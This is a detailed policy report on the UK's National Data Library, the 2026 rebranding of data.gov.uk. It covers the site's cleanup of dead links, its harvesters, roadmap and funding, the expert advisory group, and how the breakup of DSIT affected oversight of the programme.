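On 5 June 2026 the government gave the name National Data Library to data.gov.uk, a website that had been running since 2010. Most of the site is older than the library, and it is separate from the projects that need confidential records.

The government announced the early years project on the same day and gave it the headline. O'Malley points out in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that the two have little in common beyond being about data. Ian Murray, the digital minister, told O'Malley that the library was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got", and that data.gov.uk was "a bit of a mess".

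Most of the visible changes came before the launch. In March, GDS redesigned the home page, added a selection of popular data and a manual for officials, and published a roadmap. According to *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026), a post on the government blog Data in government, the site was in poor condition because of underinvestment, particularly since 2017. At least a quarter of its links led to error pages, and many listings came from organisations that had since closed. GDS decided to improve the site gradually rather than start again. The main additions in June were the new name and a set of pages on early childhood.

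### What a visitor finds

The home page, titled *The home of UK public data to inform decisions and build services*, links to collections, a directory and a data manual.

The collections are for browsing by topic, so someone who wants house prices doesn't need to know which public body records them. There are six main collections (business and economy, environment, government, land and property, people, and transport), plus the early years pages. Each page covers a topic, such as floods or council tax, and explains what the data includes, who publishes it and how to get it. Some pages also have charts.

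GDS staff choose what goes into the library. According to the National Data Library's *How we curate data*, they look for public sector data that is up to date, accurate, in demand and likely to interest a fairly wide audience of non-experts. They have no precise rules. Anyone can suggest a page, but GDS doesn't promise to add it. The data doesn't have to be free, so a page may lead to a paid Met Office service or to Ordnance Survey address data that isn't free.

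The preference for a wide audience probably makes the collections more useful to students and journalists than to AI companies, which may want highly specialised data. GDS judges demand partly by what people search for on the site and on Google. This misses people who gave up on the old data.gov.uk or don't know the data exists. GDS also uses surveys, interviews and activity on other government catalogues, which should catch some of them.

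The directory is the old data.gov.uk catalogue, with over 46,000 listings. Public bodies add their own data to it, and visitors can filter the results by publisher, topic, format or licence. The National Data Library's list of publishers still includes the Audit Commission, which closed in 2015, and several primary care trusts, which the NHS replaced in 2013. Their data might be useful to historians, but these entries get in the way of anyone looking for current figures. On the home page, GDS describes the directory as something "which we're working on".

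The data manual is mainly for people who work with data in the public sector. It consists largely of links to guidance elsewhere on subjects such as security, data protection, AI and how to build an API. GDS compiled it because officials had complained that the guidance was hard to find, repetitive and sometimes contradictory. Putting the links in one place doesn't resolve the contradictions, and GDS now plans to test a version that people can read as a guide.

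### From a Scottish flood map to the search page

About 80% of the listings in the directory arrive through automated harvesters. One of these listings is for a Scottish map of surface water flooding, the kind that happens when heavy rain can't drain away. GDS's instructions for publishers, *Harvest data*, and its technical manual from before the rebuild, *Common support tasks for data.gov.uk and CKAN*, make it possible to follow the map roughly from start to finish:

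1. A Scottish public body puts the map file on a public server.
2. It writes a metadata record with a title, a description and a link to the file. For map data, the record normally follows GEMINI, a British standard for describing geographic information.
3. The record goes into SpatialData.gov.scot, Scotland's own catalogue of map data.
4. Someone with a publisher's account on data.gov.uk gives the harvester the address of the Scottish catalogue and chooses how often it should visit.
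5. On each visit, the harvester first gathers the identifiers of records that have changed. It then fetches those records and updates the directory.
6. A visitor searches the directory, sees the title and the start of the description, and follows the link. The file comes from the publisher's server.

The library links to publishers' files and doesn't keep copies of them. The technical manual lists only one exception, the charts that show how public bodies organise their staff. If a publisher moves a file, the link breaks, and GDS can't fix it without finding out where the file went. Under the manual, support staff refer complaints about a dataset to the organisation that published it.

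The flood map also shows how badly the process can go wrong. Searching for it in the National Data Library's *Search directory* returns 62 results. The first 15 have the same title and opening words, are dated between 13 and 21 September 2026, and have web addresses ending in consecutive numbers from 577 to 591. GDS has not explained this. The most likely cause is that the harvester was creating a new listing on each visit instead of updating the old one.

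The title is "Surface Water Flood Maps (FRM_FH_SURFACE_WATER_VELOCITY_M)". Its 58 characters are within GDS's limit of 65, but more than half of them are a file code, and GDS asks for plain English where possible. The description starts with a list of flood probabilities and breaks off. Only the word "velocity" in the code suggests that this map shows how fast the water would flow. The September dates may also be wrong, and could well be the days on which the harvester ran. Lanman and Panayotova, who work on the site, acknowledge that the current harvesters limit how accurately it can show when a dataset was created or updated.

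### Cleaning up the links

GDS made dead links its main priority, because feedback and research showed that they were easily the biggest problem for users. O'Malley had heard of one count that put the number at 8,000. In June 2026 the team ran automated tests on 250,260 links from 51,203 datasets, and 89,217 of the links, or 36%, came back with a possible error. Lanman and Panayotova describe how the team divided them according to how confident it was that the link was really dead:

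| Group | Links | What happened when the program tried the link |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 45,681 | The server replied that the page was not found (error 404) or gone (410), or the program couldn't find or connect to a server |
| Less confident | 43,536 | The server refused access (403), didn't reply in time, rejected the request as faulty (400), had a fault of its own (500) or complained of too many requests (429) |

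Links that returned the less certain errors could still work for a person. Some websites block automated visitors, so a test returns error 403 even though anyone with a browser could open the file. An API may return error 400 because the test left out a detail that a real request would include, such as a date. The team therefore retried doubtful links with software that operates a real web browser, and checked some by hand.

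GDS also wrote to the publishers. Some corrected their links, some confirmed that the data had gone, and others, often those with large catalogues, asked for more time. Lanman and Panayotova were "pleasantly surprised" by how warmly publishers reacted to hearing that data.gov.uk had a team again. By 12 November GDS had removed 60,818 links and repaired others, and the share of broken links had fallen from over 30% to about 7%.

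This saves visitors a lot of time, but it doesn't mean they can get much more data. Suppose 30 of a catalogue's 100 links are dead. If staff delete 25 of the dead links, five of the remaining 75 are dead, and the broken share falls from 30% to about 7%. But visitors can still download only the same 70 files.

GDS did more than delete links, but it hasn't published how many it repaired. Deleting 60,818 links and changing nothing else would have cut the share of links with possible errors from 36% to 15%. The rest of the fall must have come from repairs, false alarms and new links that work. A picture of the team's dashboard that GDS published in November showed 205,684 working links and 15,564 with errors. That total is about 32,000 more than the deletions would have left, so publishers had probably added many new links by then, unless the dashboard counts links differently.

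Links broke mostly because the data had moved or disappeared. NHS trusts and councils merged or closed and took down their websites, and some companies that stored data for public bodies went out of business. Deleting a broken link doesn't restore the data. If a trust's waiting-time figures went offline with its website, someone would have to find a copy and publish it again.

GDS used to keep dead links as a historical record. It now relies on the UK Government Web Archive, run by the National Archives, to preserve old websites, though Lanman and Panayotova accept that public bodies do not always archive files before removing them. The change is reasonable, because few visitors to a data catalogue are looking for data that is no longer available. But the original address is often the easiest way to find an archived page, so the trust's figures may now be harder to find. The search page also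 now hides datasets with no links, including those that have lost them all, unless the visitor ticks a box. GDS could avoid most of this harm by publishing a list of the links it removed.

A working link doesn't always lead straight to data, either. The only data link in the listing for the Department for Transport's *Road Safety Data* (2025) goes to a page on GOV.UK, because the data "has moved". A person needs only one more click, but a program written to read a table of accidents from that link gets a web page instead.

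Dead links will also build up again unless publishers change their habits or GDS keeps testing. If a publisher's record still contains a dead address, the next harvest could put it back. GDS has started to redesign the harvesters from the ground up and plans to have them check links.

### The October 2026 roadmap

GDS updated its plans for the site in October and promised to do so at least every six months. It divided the work by how soon it expects to start:

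| Stage | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Now | Rebuild the search so that people can look by topic, place, period or format; move to newer hosting; redesign the harvesters; add to the collections; fix problems found in a September accessibility review |
| Next | Keep the collections easy to browse as they grow; make APIs easier to find and understand; improve publishing by hand; rewrite the data manual |
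| Later | Guide people to data that isn't open; find out which data is in demand; show how datasets relate to each other; explore connections with other data services; test AI features and safe places to experiment with data |

The work under "now" is mostly repair. The platform is over ten years old, and GDS says the platform's technology limits what the site can offer. The ideas under "later" would make the site much more than a catalogue, but they have no dates, and GDS describes them as "aims rather than confirmed commitments".

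GDS also said it does not plan "at the moment" to replace data services run by departments and specialist bodies, such as the Met Office. Nor does it plan to require public bodies to publish data or follow common standards, provide tools for exchanging data, or store data for others.

Government imposes some duties of this kind separately from the library. *Data asset management policy in government*, which the data manual links to, requires departments to identify and record their data and report it centrally. Guidance on the most critical data is mandatory for central departments and the public bodies attached to them. None of this reporting obliges them to publish anything, so a department can comply in full without changing the public directory.

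### Starting small or shrinking

The October plans look modest beside the January update, in which DSIT set out what it hoped better public data would achieve:

| January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public bodies share and reuse data at scale, so that people get services suited to them | Data exchange tools are out of scope |
| The library tests ways to reform the whole public sector's use of data | Compulsory publication and standards are out of scope |
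| A survey of innovators helps decide which datasets to prioritise | Finding out which data is in demand is an aim for later |
| Data fuels the development of advanced AI | APIs come next, and AI features later |
| The Health Data Research Service works with the library | Connections with other data services are an aim for later |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the October roadmap covers only the website and the kickstarters continue alongside it. Leaving exchange tools off the website doesn't rule out building them elsewhere. The entry on demand is harder to explain, because DSIT's survey had closed about eight months earlier and GDS did not mention it.

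There is a good case for starting small. A third of the links on data.gov.uk appeared to be faulty, and any ambitious service built on it would have inherited the faults. An AI assistant that relied on the directory would have met the same faulty links as a person, and might have invented a number to replace the missing data. The site also needs no new legal powers and involves no personal data, so it avoids most of what frightened the people Ipsos interviewed. Officials had not settled what the library was for, so building something expensive would have been risky. O'Malley was told that the team had hired very talented people but lacked "strategic direction". The site also shows the permanent secretaries whom Global Government Forum interviewed what the library looks like in practice, which they had wanted to know.

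GDS also reports that users find the collections a useful starting point. It gives no figures, but the claim is easy to believe because what people had before was less useful.

The argument that the programme shrank rests mainly on what the government had said about it. According to Public Digital, the promise had been "shared, interoperable data infrastructure across public services". The Tony Blair Institute had wanted secure access to linked records. In the press release for the launch, *Faster support for children to get school ready*, the government said that turning data.gov.uk into the library "fulfills a manifesto commitment". But the manifesto had promised that the library would bring research programmes together. A catalogue of open data doesn't do that, and it helps public services only indirectly. O'Malley thought a £100 million budget implied something more ambitious than an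 updated website.

Murray seemed to think so too. In the interview he described three stages. GDS would first fix the links and get the existing datasets maintained, then add more data and a way to search across it, and then help companies innovate with it, possibly for a fee. The October roadmap covers the first stage and part of the second. He also imagined the library, "in a utopian world", using personal data to improve services for individuals. He said there was no rule yet for deciding which data should be free and which the government should sell.

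Ritchie (2026) also criticised the status quo, without mentioning the library, and had a much cheaper idea. Her article, *UK by Numbers*, introduced a website of charts on subjects such as tax, crime and housing that she had built in her free time, with an AI coding tool to help with the charts. Ritchie works for Our World in Data, which publishes similar charts for the whole world. Five months after the library opened, she found that official figures existed but were scattered, and that the latest versions were often hard to find. She suggested that the government hire one or two people to do the job properly, for about £100,000 a year. Her site and the library's collections have much the same purpose, and it isn't obvious that the official version is better. But GDS also has to look after tens of thousands of listings and deal with the bodies that publish them, while Ritchie can pick the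 figures she likes.

O'Malley's most serious criticism is that GDS cannot make anyone publish. When GDS moved departments onto GOV.UK in the early 2010s, it could approve or refuse digital spending across government, so departments had to follow its rules. Murray told O'Malley that the library would use "more carrot than stick", because departments that improve their data get cheaper and better services. This is true of some data, but the benefit often goes to a different department from the one that does the work.

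The old powers would solve only part of the problem. Many of the listings come from councils and Scotland, where a veto over Whitehall's spending would have little effect. Forcing reluctant bodies to publish could also fill the directory with more files like the flood map. A duty to describe published data properly and keep its links working would be easier to defend, and would have prevented much of the mess GDS has spent the year clearing up.

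Starting with repairs was probably right, then, but it doesn't follow that the rest will come.

### What the government can count

On 9 October Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and how many to commercial developers. He also asked for the median time between a request for access and its approval. The library is not a service that vets people and grants them access to confidential data, so these questions don't fit it.

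The minister Stephanie Peacock replied ten days later, in a written parliamentary answer, that the library was open to everyone. She said it had over 80 new collection pages and over 46,000 other datasets, most of them available instantly. For a few, users need a licence from the publisher, and the library directs them to the terms. What happens after that is unknown because "inter-organisational dialogue is not tracked".

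So the government can't say how long people wait for a licence, how many publishers refuse one or how many applicants give up. The datasets that need a licence are a small minority, but they may include some of the most valuable, since publishers have more reason to restrict data that people would pay for. Peacock also didn't divide the figures between researchers and companies. The library couldn't easily do so, because users don't have to identify themselves.

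The figures she did give measure what is on the site, not how people use it. Other organisations publish the 46,000 datasets, and many were in the directory long before it became the library. The total may also count the same data many times, as the flood map suggests. It is lower than the 51,203 datasets whose links GDS tested in June, which could be a good sign if the missing listings didn't lead to any data. The 80 pages are also hard to interpret, because some link to several datasets.

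Downloads are difficult to count because the files are on other organisations' servers. GDS can see that someone opened the page for the flood map, and it could record whether they clicked on the link. Only the publisher knows whether the download worked, and neither organisation knows what, if anything, the person used the map for. GDS could ask the largest publishers for their monthly download figures and the time they take to grant licences. This information wouldn't show what the data was worth, but GDS could use it to answer more of Spencer's question than Peacock could.

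GDS has recorded visits to the site for years. It also surveyed users before the changes and did further research six months later to see whether they had become more satisfied, but by early December 2026 it appeared to have published no results from the survey or the later research.

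## Who runs, funds and scrutinises the programme

The government has given one figure for the funding of the whole National Data Library programme, "over £100 million", and does not appear to have published a breakdown by year or project.

### Where the £100 million comes from

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, set departments' budgets for several years ahead in the Spending Review. She added £1.2 billion to DSIT's funding for digital work across government, bringing it to £1.9 billion. The library's £100 million is about a twentieth of that. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists other things the £1.9 billion has to pay for, including the GOV.UK app, a digital wallet, AI tools for the public sector and the replacement of old computer systems.

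The review covers day-to-day spending until 2028–29 and capital investment until 2029–30, according to *Spending Review 2025* (2025), a summary by the Henry Royce Institute, a materials research centre. The new budgets began in April 2026. Spread evenly over three or four years, the library's £100 million comes to between £25 million and £33 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the more than £26 billion the public sector spends annually on digital technology.

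DSIT's spending plans for 2026–27 increased GDS's own budget by a confusingly similar amount, £117.2 million, according to Think Digital Partners' *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (2026). That money is for GDS's work as a whole, so although some of it may be for the library, it isn't the library's budget.

No minister appears to have said whether the £100 million was kept after DSIT was broken up in July 2026. A team that changes department normally takes its budget with it, and GDS was still repairing the website in November. But new prime ministers have their own priorities, and Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Andy Burnham scrapped the government's digital identity scheme within days of taking office and put the money towards a tax cut on electricity bills. The library is much less controversial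 than digital identity.

### The architecture contract

In November 2025 GDS used some of the money to hire esynergy to design the library's federated architecture. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, lists the value as £548,200 for work from 17 November 2025 to 18 May 2026.

The OECD gives a higher figure, £650,000, which is almost certainly the tender's maximum rather than the amount awarded. Stotles' *National Data Library Data Architecture Design*, a copy of the tender, divides that maximum into £550,000 for the first six months and £100,000 for a possible three-month extension, before VAT.

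The £37,500 contract for Cognizant's work on the AI guidelines brings the total to £585,700, or about 0.6% of £100 million. Both contracts began before the new budgets, so some of the money may have come from an earlier budget. Most of the library's costs are probably staff salaries, which contract notices don't show.

GDS said in the tender that whenever officials build a service that needs people's addresses, they either go to a lot of trouble to get the data as a one-off or ask the public for it again. It wanted a limited set of trusted datasets that public bodies could reuse, and it named public sector data teams as the first users.

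It isn't clear how much of this plan is left. In a parliamentary written answer in October 2026, DCMS described the library as the transformation of the government's open data portal into a "single trusted gateway". The answer didn't mention a federated architecture, but the question was about access to datasets, so the omission doesn't prove that DCMS had dropped the idea.

GDS's own programme board and design authority had to accept the design work, and anything that affected other departments needed the support of the Chief Data Officers Council, which brings together senior data officials from across government. GDS expected esynergy, a contractor hired for six months, to lead the negotiations with help from GDS staff. Departments had often been reluctant to share data for years.

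GDS wanted a design it could publish by the end of March 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. The underlying work has continued since the move to DCMS. Durkee and colleagues reported in September that a small team in the Office of the Chief Data Officer had spent the past year identifying the "foundational data" that public services most need to share. They called it a discovery team, although GDS had told bidders a year earlier that the architecture project was already in alpha. The two pieces of work may have moved at different speeds, but it is hard to design a system for sharing the most important data before identifying that data.

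### The Expert Advisory Group

DSIT set up the National Data Library Expert Advisory Group in September 2025 to "support and challenge" the programme. Its job was to review proposals, advise on whether they were practical, share lessons from earlier schemes, suggest ways to strengthen public confidence and point out legal problems with data sharing. It had no power to make decisions.

Its co-chairs were Aimee Smith, the Government Chief Data Officer, and Dom Hallas, the executive director of the Startup Coalition. The other members DSIT lists are:

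- Rachel Coldicutt, who works on the ethics and social impact of technology
- Sharada Nia Davidson, an economist at the University of Strathclyde
- David Ford, who directs population data science at Swansea University
- Ben Goldacre, who directs the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford
- Paul Maltby, director of public services at the AI consultancy Faculty
- Karen Meechan, chief executive of ScotlandIS, the trade body for Scotland's technology sector
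- Elizabeth Scott, who runs Turing Innovation Catalyst Manchester, which supports AI in Greater Manchester
- Cathie Sudlow, a professor of neurology at Edinburgh who wrote the Sudlow Review of health data
- Jamie Vicary, a computer scientist at Cambridge
- Stian Westlake, head of the ESRC

The members knew a great deal about research data, but none came from a privacy campaign group or a council. Councils publish much of the data on the site and hold many of the records that the health and care projects need. Three members worked in Scotland and one in Wales, but none worked in Northern Ireland, where many of the people Ipsos interviewed had doubted that the benefits would reach them.

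The choice of chairs also made the group a weak check on the programme. Smith was a senior official responsible for government data, and her post now covers the library. Hallas led a lobby group whose members want more public data and would gain from getting it cheaply. His advice could still be right, and start-ups are clearly among the library's intended users. But participants in the Ipsos study worried most about companies getting data, and neither chair was an obvious person to press that concern.

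The published record does not show what the group advised, including whether members warned officials about the library's name or whether officials listened. The group's official page contains only its terms of reference, with no minutes or recommendations. DSIT put that page online on the day it announced the kickstarters, about four months after setting up the group.

The group closed in September 2026. The official page doesn't give a reason, but DSIT had invited members to serve for 12 months, with a review to follow, so the group may simply have reached the end of its term. The page says the library now draws on "external advisers and government Chief Data Officers", but doesn't name the advisers.

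### The breakup of DSIT

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. The department was three years old. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, sets out where its main responsibilities went:

| Work | New home | Connection with the library |
|---|---|---|
| GDS | DCMS, which gained "Digital" in its name | Runs the library |
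| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Depends partly on whether departments' data is ready for AI |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Researchers are among the library's intended users |

The government's main argument was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments where they can have the most effect. It justified the larger DCMS by citing the "inseparable nature of culture and technology". This is a reasonable argument for putting telecoms, broadcasting and online safety together, since people now watch television on their phones, but it doesn't really explain why a culture department should run a team that wants to match tax records with benefit claims.

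The move has one practical advantage for the library. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) lists the public bodies connected with the department, including the Natural History Museum, which runs the Creative Content Exchange, and the National Archives, GDS's partner on the legal project. The National Archives answers directly to Parliament, but its officials and GDS's may still find it easier to work together.

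The same chart shows that, as of September, the Government Chief Data Officer is in the GDS Digital Transformation group under Emily Middleton, who reports to the department's top official, Susannah Storey. The Government Chief AI Officer is also in Middleton's group, although the Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption. GDS wrote the guidelines on AI-ready data, so a department using them for an AI project may have to deal with both GDS and the Cabinet Office.

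The ministers responsible for the library also changed. Lisa Nandy, who stayed on as culture secretary, is the third cabinet minister in charge of it since the 2024 election, after Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall. Ian Murray, who as digital minister had explained the library to O'Malley in June, was minister for creative industries, media and online safety by October.

### What the critics feared

Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among DSIT's problems. But the Startup Coalition and techUK called breaking up the department "the wrong change at the wrong time" and warned that it would slow work on digital government, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*.

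The most immediate worry was delay. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee that had scrutinised DSIT, feared the change would overload the departments taking on its work. It also meant GDS was moving for the second time in two years. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that her committee had found the first move, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024, caused "operational delays". A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

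Some of this confusion certainly happened. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still asking which ministers were responsible for what, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports Onwurah's complaint that ministers had not confirmed journalists' accounts of where DSIT's teams would go.

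It remained unclear for much longer which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee that scrutinises DCMS, wrote to Murray to ask. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked what the government was doing to support the market for licensing creative work. The prospects of the Creative Content Exchange depend partly on the answers.

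The longer-term worry was about power. GDS owed its early influence over departments to the Cabinet Office's backing, while Ball describes DCMS as "traditionally a minnow". Coldicutt, then still a member of the advisory group, told Ball she expected ambitious plans for digital public services to recede while DCMS concentrated on online safety. She added that a quieter period might be welcome after years of breathless announcements.

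This matters little for redesigning a search page, which GDS can do from any department. It matters more for linking records on household income, because GDS needs HMRC and DWP to cooperate and a culture secretary has little to offer them in return. GDS had already lost the Cabinet Office's backing in 2024, so the latest move probably worsened an existing weakness.

### The effect on the library so far

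The website team doesn't seem to have lost much time, judging by the repairs Lanman and Panayotova described in November. The clearest direct burden is legal, because ministers have to deal separately with the transfer of DSIT's new data-sharing powers to DCMS.

The effect on the kickstarters is harder to judge, because most had published no results by July and most still had none by December. The legal project is the best test because it was moving into its alpha phase just before the breakup. It appears to have published nothing since. The reorganisation may be part of the reason, though government projects often run late anyway.

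### The committee's report on digital government

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which Onwurah chairs, had been examining GDS since before the breakup. It published its report, *Rewiring the state*, on 3 June 2026, two days before the library opened. The report is separate from the study of permanent secretaries with almost the same title. The committee held five evidence sessions and concluded that the government had a vision for digital services but no detailed, measurable plan to deliver it. It thought the government's roadmap would have been much better with overall measures of progress.

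The committee also found that the government's data on its own digital spending was too poor for it to make informed decisions or hold anyone to account. Middleton, then a director-general at DSIT, told the MPs that there was "serious fragmentation" in this spending. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State said officials had tried to map it, but the exercise took so long that they didn't want to repeat it every year.

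The committee said the government's information security fell short of the standards needed to earn public trust or prevent another massive data breach. It also criticised exaggerated promises, such as a supposed £45 billion a year in savings from digitisation. It thought such claims damaged the government's credibility and taught civil servants that optimism would be rewarded more than results.

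In its call for evidence, quoted in a submission that UK Parliament published, the committee asked how the government should take the library forward. The Open Data Institute replied that the library should be ready for AI from the start, and recommended Croissant, a standard way of describing datasets so that software can interpret them. Yet the summary of the final report doesn't mention the library, and none of the committee's headline conclusions is about it.

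Several of them apply to the library anyway. Its budget has no published breakdown, and the later items on its website roadmap have no dates. Security matters most for the kickstarters that link records. If HMRC sends earnings data to another department, the data is only as safe as that department's systems.

### The government's response

The government had two months to respond, but the prime minister changed and DSIT ceased to exist before it did. The committee, by then renamed the Science and Technology Committee, described the response on 22 October in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

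The government said its financial systems don't allow it to publish annual figures for digital spending by departments and public bodies, but that it would consider how to improve this "over time". DCMS could presumably still add up the costs of a single programme, so this limitation doesn't explain the lack of a breakdown for the library.

It accepted some of the committee's other recommendations. It agreed to write a strategy for reducing its dependence on a few large technology suppliers, and promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on outdated computer systems. The action plan could help the library, since old systems are one reason departments find it hard to connect their data.

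However, it refused to name the departments and public bodies that had not yet adopted basic data protection practices. There is a decent security argument for this, because a public list would show hackers where to start. The refusal also means people can't find out whether a department that wants to link their records is on the list. Giving the list to MPs in confidence would avoid helping hackers and at least reduce the problem of public scrutiny.

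The committee had also recommended a Government Chief Digital Officer with the rank of permanent secretary, senior enough to deal with the heads of HMRC and DWP as an equal. The committee said the government did not engage with the idea. Onwurah said that abolishing DSIT had added to the doubts about who was responsible for digital reform.

### The September hearing and who scrutinises the library now

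The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the breakup on 15 September. Its *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses: Simon Kaye of Re:State and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government; Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering and Paul Nurse of the Royal Society; and Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute and Dom Hallas.

Two of the six had close links to the library. Hallas had co-chaired the advisory group, which closed that month, and Gilbert's institute had proposed the most ambitious version of the library. No minister gave evidence, but the three cabinet ministers who had taken over DSIT's work had sent a joint letter a week earlier. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the letter and the transcripts but no report. The hearing was a one-off rather than part of an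 inquiry.

Because of the breakup, the Commons was due to change its rules on 14 September, the day before the hearing, so that the committee's official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) points out that this was the arrangement before DSIT existed. The committee that knows most about GDS therefore no longer has formal responsibility for scrutinising the department that runs GDS, although it has kept pursuing its report on digital government.

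Dinenage's committee is now responsible for scrutinising DCMS, and also has to cover the BBC, the arts, sport and online safety. Individual MPs can still ask about the library, as Ben Spencer did in October, but they can get figures only if ministers have collected them.
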